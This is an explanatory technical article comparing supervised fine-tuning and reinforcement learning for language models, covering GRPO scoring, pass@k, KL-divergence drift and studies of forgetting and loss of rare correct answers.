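# How reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change a language model: rare cases and output drift

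## How the two methods train a model, and what is claimed about them

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions or work through a hard problem to the end. Developers therefore train it further, mostly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example answers written by people or other models, and training makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely and the others less likely.

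A common claim is that RL improves a model's performance on typical inputs but does little for rare, domain-specific cases, and that supervised examples cover those cases and keep the model's outputs from drifting.

The claim has three parts, which need separate tests because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Testing whether RL neglects rare cases requires scoring those cases separately before and after RL, since they barely affect an average over all inputs. Testing whether supervised examples cover rare cases requires comparing models trained with and without such examples. Testing whether supervised examples limit output drift requires specifying what the outputs might drift from, such as the pretrained model or ordinary human language, and then measuring the distance.

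Not all practitioners divide the work this way. Sharon Zhou, in an O'Reilly series on post-training, agrees that SFT should come first because it gives RL a stable start. But she nearly reverses the common view of rare cases by crediting RL, not SFT, with handling tricky edge cases. She argues that RL can bring out behaviors too rare to appear in any set of examples. She points to a penalty term within RL for limiting drift.

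### What each method optimizes

Both methods train a policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that each token also becomes part of the context for the next, so a small change early in an answer can change everything after it.

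SFT minimizes the average, over the example pairs, of

−log π(y | x).

With natural logarithms, an example answer with probability 0.9 contributes a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The examples to which the model gives the lowest probability therefore have the most influence on training. The formula contains no term for answers outside the example set. Their probabilities change only as a side effect, because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one and all prompts share the same network weights.

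RL maximizes the expected reward, that is, the average of r(x, y) when the prompts x come from a training set and the answers y come from the policy itself. Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance. Without the penalty, the objective neither rewards nor penalizes variety. If ten different answers to a prompt are all correct, a policy that always gives the same one gets the same reward as one that spreads its probability over all ten.

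The SFT and RL objectives are closely related. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the SFT update as an RL update in which the exact example gets a reward of 1/π(y | x) and every other answer gets zero. An example to which the model gives probability 0.5 then has a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.01 has a reward of 100. In this form, SFT gives unlikely examples a very large weight, which helps to teach the model something it almost never does but may hurt if the rest of the policy is meant to stay the same.

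The two methods ordinarily differ in the source of the answers they train on. Zhao and colleagues define off-policy data as answers that do not come from the current policy: human demonstrations, another model's outputs, or answers saved from an earlier version of the same model. On-policy data are answers freshly sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy examples can expose a model to behavior it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy training works on the mistakes the model actually makes. Both methods draw their prompts from a fixed collection, so neither trains on a kind of case that is missing from it. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 project that trained a model for mathematics, took its roughly 144,000 RL questions from the SFT data.

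SFT usually uses off-policy data and RL usually uses on-policy data, but neither has to. A developer can sample answers from the model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them, which is supervised training on the model's own output. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares two versions of this procedure. Sampling from the continually updated model gave clearly better results on two benchmarks than sampling from the initial SFT model, though the gap opened only later in training. Any comparison of SFT with RL may therefore be a comparison of two sources of data.

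### How GRPO scores an answer

Much of the recent evidence concerns RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check supplies the reward. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes checks that compare an answer with a known solution, checks that run generated code against tests, and checks on constraints such as format. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

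A reward of 1 or 0 carries little information unless it is compared with the expected reward, because a model will usually answer an easy question correctly anyway. Older RL methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this network. For each prompt, the model samples a group of complete answers, or rollouts. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then assigns the resulting score to every token in that answer.

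Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58, so the eight scores sum to zero. The update raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones.

In Mroueh's general formula, if the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, a correct answer scores √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one scores −√(p/(1 − p)). With one success in a group of eight answers, the correct answer scores +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With seven successes, each correct answer scores +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. GRPO therefore gives a rare success a large weight if the group contains one.

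Often, all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. Every reward then equals the mean, so every score is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If the policy solves a prompt once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Larger groups help but take more compute. With 16 answers per prompt, the number used in *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system from ByteDance and several universities, the figure is 85%. With the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*, it is still 53%.

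The *DAPO* system discards groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect and samples further prompts until the batch is full. This saves computation, but the model learns nothing from the discarded prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size biases training toward a narrow range of medium difficulty, and proposes drawing more samples for the prompts that need them.

GRPO also limits how quickly rare tokens can become more likely, through a safeguard inherited from earlier methods. To keep training stable, the algorithm stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, commonly 20%, relative to the policy that produced the samples. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, whereas one at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never applies. *DAPO* raises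 the upper limit to 28% for this reason and reports more varied samples.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

"Rare case" has two meanings in this literature, and arguments about one often borrow evidence about the other.

A rare prompt is a kind of input that seldom occurs. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, train a model on simulated patients, whom it must question before choosing a treatment. One of these patients has abdominal pain that requires emergency care, while many others have complaints that do not. A rare answer is a correct answer that the model gives to a particular prompt with low probability. The prompt itself may be ordinary, such as an algebra competition problem that the model solves in one attempt out of a hundred. Conversely, a model may respond correctly nearly every time to a rare prompt, such as an emergency that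 appears once in ten thousand conversations.

Rare prompts and rare answers also cause problems for different reasons. RL maximizes average reward, so gains on common prompts can hide losses on rare ones. Suppose emergencies make up 1% of prompts, and RL raises success on the other 99% from 0.80 to 0.90 while success on emergencies falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Average success still rises from 0.798 to 0.893, so the training curve looks good. The SFT loss is also an average, so it gives rare prompts no special weight either. SFT covers them only to the extent that someone has included them, with good answers, in the example set. The problem with rare answers is sampling, because RL cannot reinforce an answer that never appears in a sampled group. Adding more emergencies to the prompt set addresses the averaging problem but not the sampling problem.

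The standard measure for rare answers is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the policy solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.01 this gives 1% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred. A benchmark score averages pass@k over the problems, so the ranking of two models can depend on k. For example, on a test of two problems, model A might solve them with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05, and model B with 0.90 and 0. At k = 1, model B scores higher, 45% to 17.5%. At k = 100, model A scores more than 99% and model B scores 50%, because model B has no chance of solving the second problem on any attempt.

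In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives values that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore draws n answers, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k answers picked from the n without replacement include at least one correct answer. With two correct answers out of eight and k = 4, this gives 79%, while the formula with p = 0.25 gives 68%.

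Pass@k measures coverage of answers. It does not measure performance on rare prompts unless the benchmark contains them, and even then a single average can hide the results on those prompts.

### Two directions of drift

Measuring drift requires a reference model and a measure of difference from it. The usual measure, KL divergence, can be computed in two directions, which can rank the same two models differently. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C. One new policy almost never gives B, while another has started giving C. The table shows both divergences for each policy, computed with natural logarithms.

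| | A | B | C | KL(reference ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that drops B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Policy that takes up C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL, written KL(reference ‖ policy), averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the reference's answers. It is large when the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference does give. Reverse KL, written KL(policy ‖ reference), averages over the policy's answers, and is large when the policy often gives an answer that the reference rarely gives. The two measures can therefore disagree about which of two models drifted less.

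In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert derives a different direction of divergence for each training method. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing a forward divergence from the example data to the policy, which forces the policy to leave some probability on everything in the examples. Because this divergence is measured from the examples and not from the base model, it does nothing to preserve answers that the base model used to give but the examples lack. The derivation therefore does not show that SFT preserves variety and RL destroys it.

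The KL penalty in RL is a reverse divergence, and its reference is an actual earlier model, usually the one produced by SFT. Lambert shows that with this penalty, the ideal result of RL is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference is right 25% of the time and β = 0.5, correct answers gain a factor of 7.4 over wrong ones, and the success rate rises to 71%. All correct answers receive the same factor, so in this ideal case a rare correct answer keeps its probability relative to common correct ones. Real training uses finite samples and approximate updates, so it may not reach this result.

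Many recent recipes also leave out the KL penalty. The *DAPO* team dropped it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Lambert reports that the 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were also trained without it. In his team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. An argument about drift that relies on the KL penalty does not apply to these systems.

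### The usual order, and three positions

Developers generally apply SFT first and RL second. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, trace the current form of this recipe to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its developers found that RL alone trained slowly and produced unstructured answers that mixed languages, and that a preliminary round of SFT fixed these problems. The order affects what one can infer from a finished model, because RL usually starts from a policy already shaped by supervised examples, and its reference model also reflects those examples. A better SFT stage does not guarantee a better final model. In some experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, RL after a high-scoring SFT stage produced substantially worse results than RL applied directly to the base model.

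Researchers disagree about what the two stages do to a model. *Capsule Lens* (2026), a study of models' internal representations, describes the existing views as seemingly contradictory. Three positions matter for the common claim.

- RL stays closer to the original model than SFT does and therefore forgets less, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, argue.
- RL concentrates the policy on answers it already favored and loses rare ones, which supervised examples can keep or add; in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), RL-trained models beat their base models at k = 1 and fell behind them at large k.
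- The training data, including the question of whether the model itself wrote the answers, matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

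## The case that RL stays closer to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues report the opposite of the common claim about drift. At equal accuracy on a new task, their SFT models had moved further from the original model than their RL models and had lost more of their earlier abilities (forgetting). They argue that RL tends to end at a policy near its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers, and a theorem and experiments support this. They also argue that policies that stay near the original on the new task keep more of their performance elsewhere. This is an observed regularity, and later work has found exceptions.

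### A task with two correct answers

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B. The base model gives A 45% of the time, B 5% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%.

RL samples from the model, so about nine in ten of the correct answers it finds are A. Both answers earn a reward of 1. If the update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and lowers the probability of wrong answers to compensate, A remains nine times as likely as B. When the success rate reaches 99%, the model gives A 89.1% of the time and B 9.9%. Other ratios would earn the same reward, but this one persists because the training answers came from the model.

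SFT raises the probability of whichever answer the examples contain. If the examples always give answer B, the model moves to B, even if A was also correct and the original model was far more likely to give it. The table compares possible end points of training that have the same 99% success rate.

| | A | B | Wrong | KL(base ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
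| RL, equal reweighting | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| SFT on examples of A | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.69 | 0.71 |
| SFT on examples of B | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 3.52 | 2.84 |

A derivation in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the two sources of this distance. If the success rate goes from z to α, then

KL(base ‖ policy) = z ln(z/α) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − α)) + extra.

The first two terms total 1.61 here, which is the least drift that can produce the higher success rate. The extra term is zero if the correct answers keep their relative probabilities and the wrong answers keep theirs, and positive otherwise. SFT on examples of B adds 1.91, while SFT on examples of A adds less than 0.1. SFT therefore causes more drift when its examples are further from what the model would have written.

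Some evidence from real models supports this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is from a different model family, showed forgetting on substantially more tasks than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The theorem and its assumptions

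Shenfeld and colleagues start from the fact that when answers are sampled from a policy and the wrong ones are discarded, the remaining answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to the original policy, measured by KL(policy ‖ original). They describe RL as repeatedly filtering the current policy's answers in this way and fitting the policy to what is left. They prove that, even without a KL penalty, this process converges to the always-correct policy nearest the starting point, among those the model can represent.

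The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a single decision per prompt. The available policies must form an exponential family, a class of distributions with a convenient geometry. Every policy must give every answer some probability, and at least one must earn the full reward. Each fitting operation must be exact, or the errors must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The paper acknowledges that neural networks don't generally meet the exponential-family condition, which may prevent exact convergence. Taken literally, the full-reward condition also conflicts with the requirement that every answer have some probability, because a policy that gives wrong answers some probability can approach a perfect success rate but never reach it.

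The assumption that the policy is fully fitted to the correct answers matters more in practice, because ordinary RL takes only a small gradient step before sampling again. Suppose the toy task has one adjustable score for each of A, B and the wrong answers, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The expected gradient on a correct answer's score is that answer's probability times the failure rate, so A's score initially rises nine times as fast as B's. Following the exact gradient to 99% success leaves A at 97.8% and B at 1.2%. The odds of A over B rise from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1, and B becomes rarer than it was in the base model.

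KL(base ‖ policy) is 1.68 for this policy, only slightly above the minimum of 1.61. A policy can therefore be close to the original by this measure even after losing three-quarters of the probability of an uncommon correct answer.

### Forgetting at equal accuracy

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires writing the correct software calls. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in simulation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT solutions for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. For each question, the team kept one solution that matched the known result. The RL runs used the same prompts and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty for moving away from the original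 model cannot explain why these models stayed close to it.

The team measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they tested how well it could open and close drawers.

A run with a higher learning rate often learns more and forgets more. To compare the methods at equal accuracy, the team therefore trained dozens of models with varied settings and plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on the old ones. They kept the models within two accuracy points of the best available trade-off, fitted a curve for each method, and compared the curves rather than matched pairs of models.

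Old abilities hardly changed as RL raised accuracy on the new task, but they declined with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of earlier ability. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their earlier ability at moderate accuracy but lost it quickly as accuracy rose further. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same SFT trade-off in chemistry as the 3-billion-parameter model.

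Unlike SFT, RL also trains the model to make wrong answers less likely. To separate this effect from that of sampling, the team tested two intermediate methods on the chemistry task and found that the source of the answers made the difference. One method sampled from the model but trained only on its correct answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The other trained on stored right and wrong answers from outside the model, and it behaved like SFT.

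### The link between distance and forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed to train hundreds of runs to convergence. That would take a lot of compute with a language model, so they used a three-layer network trained jointly to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the digit task, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

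One set of SFT examples labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label with the right parity. Each method produced about 500 models, counting intermediate checkpoints. SFT and RL models fell on the same quadratic curve in KL(base ‖ policy), measured on the digit task, which accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. The reverse divergence accounted for 93%, and no measure of the size of the weight changes accounted for more than 58%. In the language models, the KL(base ‖ policy) curve accounted for 71%.

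Distance and forgetting could still have a common cause, so the team also controlled the distance directly. For each digit, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that kept the original network's relative probabilities, as in the equal-reweighting row of the toy table. SFT models trained on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than the RL models did. An SFT model trained on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network's trade-off. In this small setting, SFT drifted because of the labels it received, and better labels removed the drift.

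It is less clear why movement on one task should damage another. All tasks share the same weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism.

### Why a mode-seeking objective might forget less

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same gap in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. A larger Llama model wrote the answers used for SFT. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the two largest models. The drop is the average decrease in score on tasks the model was not trained on, so a negative drop is an improvement.

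| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT gained more on instruction following, so those rows don't compare the methods at equal accuracy. On Countdown, GRPO gained far more than SFT and forgot nothing on average. These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it left the trade-off much the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older, simpler RL algorithm, learned less than GRPO in every row but also forgot little in most of them.

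The result is puzzling given the two directions of KL divergence. SFT minimizes a forward divergence, which pushes the policy to cover everything in the examples. RL with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse divergence from the ideal policy, which lets the policy settle on one region, or mode, and neglect the rest. On the usual account, RL should therefore be the method that loses old behavior.

Chen and colleagues examined this with bell curves on a line. The target had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve that started on the old peak, SFT lost less of the old peak than RL did, which fits the usual account. By the time the policy covered 90% of the new peak, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and RL had lost 0.70.

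The order reverses if the policy has two bell curves, one already on the old peak and the other some way from the new one. SFT trains on samples from the new peak, where the policy has little probability. Training first stretches the second curve and then takes weight from the first to cover the new samples, which reduces the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. RL trains on samples from the policy. Those on the old peak already fit the target, so the first curve stays largely intact while the second shifts toward the new peak. A language model has learned many kinds of behavior, so the two-curve case is arguably the better analogy.

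The training data also matter. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a similar two-part model and finds that when SFT uses only new examples, the optimal weight on the old behavior is zero. If old examples make up 20% of the SFT data, the optimal weight is exactly 20%. The RL objective in that analysis explicitly includes the old behavior in its target, so the two methods have different targets.

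### Exceptions to the distance rule

*Retaining by Doing* supports two claims, that RL causes less forgetting and that KL divergence determines forgetting, but its evidence for the second is weaker. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between divergence and average performance loss was 0.52. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 and no loss, while SFT on the model's own initial answers to MMLU produced a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, since Countdown gave high values for every method. But even within a task, higher divergence sometimes goes with a smaller loss. On MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence in this Llama model than SFT on its own answers did, but a smaller loss.

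Two other studies found exceptions. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model kept more of its earlier performance than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence in its outputs. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift by maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL divergence. Two models had almost identical drift, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

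Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such failures occur because the relevant divergence is the one on the old tasks. They prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task can change by at most √(D/2), where D is KL(old policy ‖ new policy) over complete answers to that task's prompts. For example, a divergence of 0.02 on the old task allows a change of at most 0.1. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar, but it is attractive in practice because developers can measure it without knowing every ability the model might lose.

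### SFT with a lower learning rate

A more direct challenge is that SFT's forgetting may depend on how researchers tuned the runs. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the experiment in the table above where SFT forgot the most, Llama 8B on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially none of its earlier ability.

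They also used the chemistry dataset from *RL's Razor*, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. SFT raised chemistry accuracy by 34.6 points, while the average over nine groups of older abilities fell by 1.4. Choosing the settings by chemistry accuracy alone would have added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 points to the loss. The 1.4-point loss is hard to reconcile with the finding in *RL's Razor* that high accuracy on this task required substantial forgetting at every model size. The SFT learning rates tested in that paper went no lower than 0.00001, so a lower rate might have given a better trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried a lower rate for SFT on a model's own answers and found less forgetting but also lower accuracy on the new task.

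On-policy training kept some advantage even after careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model, given the example answer, guides the model on its own attempts. The two methods were about equal in chemistry and tool use. On bar examination questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat this tuning for RL. Their results suggest that earlier comparisons overstated the gap, and that part of the remaining gap reflects how easily each method goes wrong.

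### Tasks the base model rarely solves

The reweighting argument requires the base model to produce some correct answers already. If it succeeds with probability z, the closest always-correct policy has a KL divergence, KL(policy ‖ base), of −ln z. That is 0.7 when the model succeeds half the time, 4.6 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts and 9.2 when it succeeds once in ten thousand. The closest solution, which the theorem identifies, may therefore still be far from the base model. In the bell-curve simulation of Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting as the new peak moved further from the policy's second curve.

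Luo and colleagues also found that RL forgot less than SFT, though it still forgot a good deal. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent tasks with images, one after another, including navigation, puzzles and medical questions. They chose tasks that were unfamiliar to the base model and left it much to learn. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, average accuracy was 70.1% when measured on each task just after training on it, and 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On other benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the GSPO model 50.9% and the SFT model 44.9%. Luo and colleagues attribute the argument of *RL's Razor* partly to GRPO's KL penalty, but the experiments in *RL's Razor* did not use that penalty. When Luo and colleagues added it to their own runs, it slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting.

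### Losses that an average hides

Nearly all these comparisons measure forgetting as a change in average accuracy, but the average can stay the same while individual answers change. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives this change as 100(G − L)/N, where G is the number of questions a model newly gets right, L is the number it newly gets wrong, and N is the total number of questions. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, then gains 80 correct answers and loses 60. Its accuracy rises by two percentage points, even though it now fails a tenth of the questions it used to get right.

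Some of those flips are luck, particularly on multiple-choice tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many to expect from guessing alone. With four options and 70% accuracy before and after training, about 3% of all questions would go from right to wrong by chance. Only losses beyond that level are evidence of forgetting.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. *CapTrack* (2026), which tracked models through further training in law and medicine, found that tests of general knowledge gave an incomplete picture because robustness and default behavior suffered most. Joshi and colleagues likewise found most of the damage in tasks that required a written answer, while multiple-choice scores held up better. Four of the six language benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are multiple-choice.

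Losses on rare prompts are the hardest to see. If a model started failing every prompt of a type that makes up 1% of a benchmark, its accuracy would fall by at most one point. That is half the width of the two-point band Shenfeld and colleagues used to decide whether a model lay on the best trade-off.

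## The case that RL loses rare answers and supervised examples keep them

In the toy task with two correct answers, ordinary RL steps made the uncommon answer, B, even rarer. Researchers who think RL narrows a model argue that the same thing happens in real training because RL gives little weight to a correct answer that the model rarely produces, and because a small group of rollouts often doesn't include that answer, which leaves it out of the update. Supervised examples avoid both problems, but only for answers that someone has supplied.

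### How much weight a rare correct answer gets

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, which the model gives with probability p. SFT on that answer, plain RL and GRPO all move the network's weights along the gradient of log p on average, but by different amounts.

- SFT minimizes −log p, so it multiplies the gradient of log p by 1, however small p is.
- Plain RL maximizes the expected reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so the multiplier is p.
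- GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group. Its multiplier is therefore p/√(p(1 − p)), or √(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability of the correct answer | SFT | Plain RL | GRPO, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

GRPO recovers part of the weight that plain RL loses, but less than the table shows, because the groups used in practice are small. With eight rollouts and p = 0.01, the average multiplier is about 0.026, since 92% of the groups contain no correct answer and produce no update.

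SFT's multiplier of 1 applies only to answers in the example set. Some variants of SFT weight each example by its probability, which gives up SFT's benefit for rare answers.

GRPO's correction also depends on how often the model solves the prompt, not on how rare an answer is. Suppose the model solves a prompt half the time, with a common correct answer at 0.48 and a rare one at 0.02. Every correct rollout scores +1, so on average the common answer receives 24 times as much credit as the rare one. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, describe this as a concentration of credit, in which a form of solution receives credit in proportion to how often it appears in the group because GRPO treats all correct rollouts alike.

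### Updates that miss the rare answer

Unequal credit would matter less if every update included at least one example of the rare answer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often that fails to happen. Let m be the probability that a rollout is correct, t the probability that it belongs to some rare set of correct answers, and N the number of rollouts. The chance that a group produces an update without containing any of the rare answers is

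(1 − t)ᴺ − (m − t)ᴺ − (1 − m)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that no rollout falls in the rare set. The other two remove the groups in which every rollout is a common correct answer or every rollout is wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from such groups.

With m = 0.5 and t = 0.02, the chance that a group produces an update but contains no rare answer is 48% for two rollouts, 84% for eight, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. Pairs look safer than groups of eight only because half of all pairs produce no update. Of the pairs that do, 96% miss the rare answers. Large groups are safer because they usually contain a rare answer. The groups of 8 to 16 that many developers use produce updates often but usually miss the rare answers.

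An update can also make a rare answer rarer when the sampled group doesn't include it. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer A with probability 60%, a rare correct answer B with probability 2% and a wrong answer with probability 38%. A group of eight samples contains five copies of A and three wrong answers. As in the earlier toy task, one adjustable number per answer determines the probabilities through a softmax. GRPO's scores sum to zero within a group, so the update raises A's number and lowers the wrong answer's by the same amount, leaving B's unchanged. If that amount is 0.5, A rises to 79.8%, the wrong answer falls to 18.6% and B falls to 1.6%. The success rate rises from 62% to 81%, but B loses about a fifth of its probability because A gains more than the wrong answer loses.

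On a prompt that the model usually fails, the same update would raise B's probability slightly, because the wrong answer would have more probability to lose. So the loss begins as the model becomes good at a prompt. Plyusov and colleagues prove a more general result for a slightly different update rule, which also lowers the probability of every unsampled answer when the batch's reward is positive overall. They then simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but with intermediate group sizes it ended up concentrated on a small share of the correct answers.

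F-GRPO, the proposed remedy, multiplies every score in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. With γ at 0.5, a group with one correct rollout in eight keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. This weakens the updates that most concentrate the policy.

### Losses on benchmarks

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with different group sizes. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks and on three other tests that cover instruction following, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

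| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Math pass@1 | Math pass@256 | Other pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.7 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

The dip at intermediate group sizes fits the formula, although the formula cannot predict at which group size the dip will occur in real training. A more direct measurement, on a fixed set of correct solutions that the base model rarely wrote, also shows this pattern. GRPO with eight rollouts reduced the model's log-probability on these solutions by more than GRPO with two or 32 rollouts did.

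In mathematics, RL did not always reduce coverage. With two rollouts per prompt, GRPO beat the base model on both pass@1 and pass@256. CISPO, a variant of GRPO, reached a pass@256 of 73.2 with eight rollouts. On the other tests, every RL model in the table fell below the base model, and F-GRPO recovered only about half of GRPO's loss.

Some of F-GRPO's benefit comes from its smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates, math pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 69.2, most of the way to F-GRPO's 70.3. The focal weight made a bigger difference on the other tests, where GRPO with the lower learning rate scored 57.9 and F-GRPO scored 63.3.

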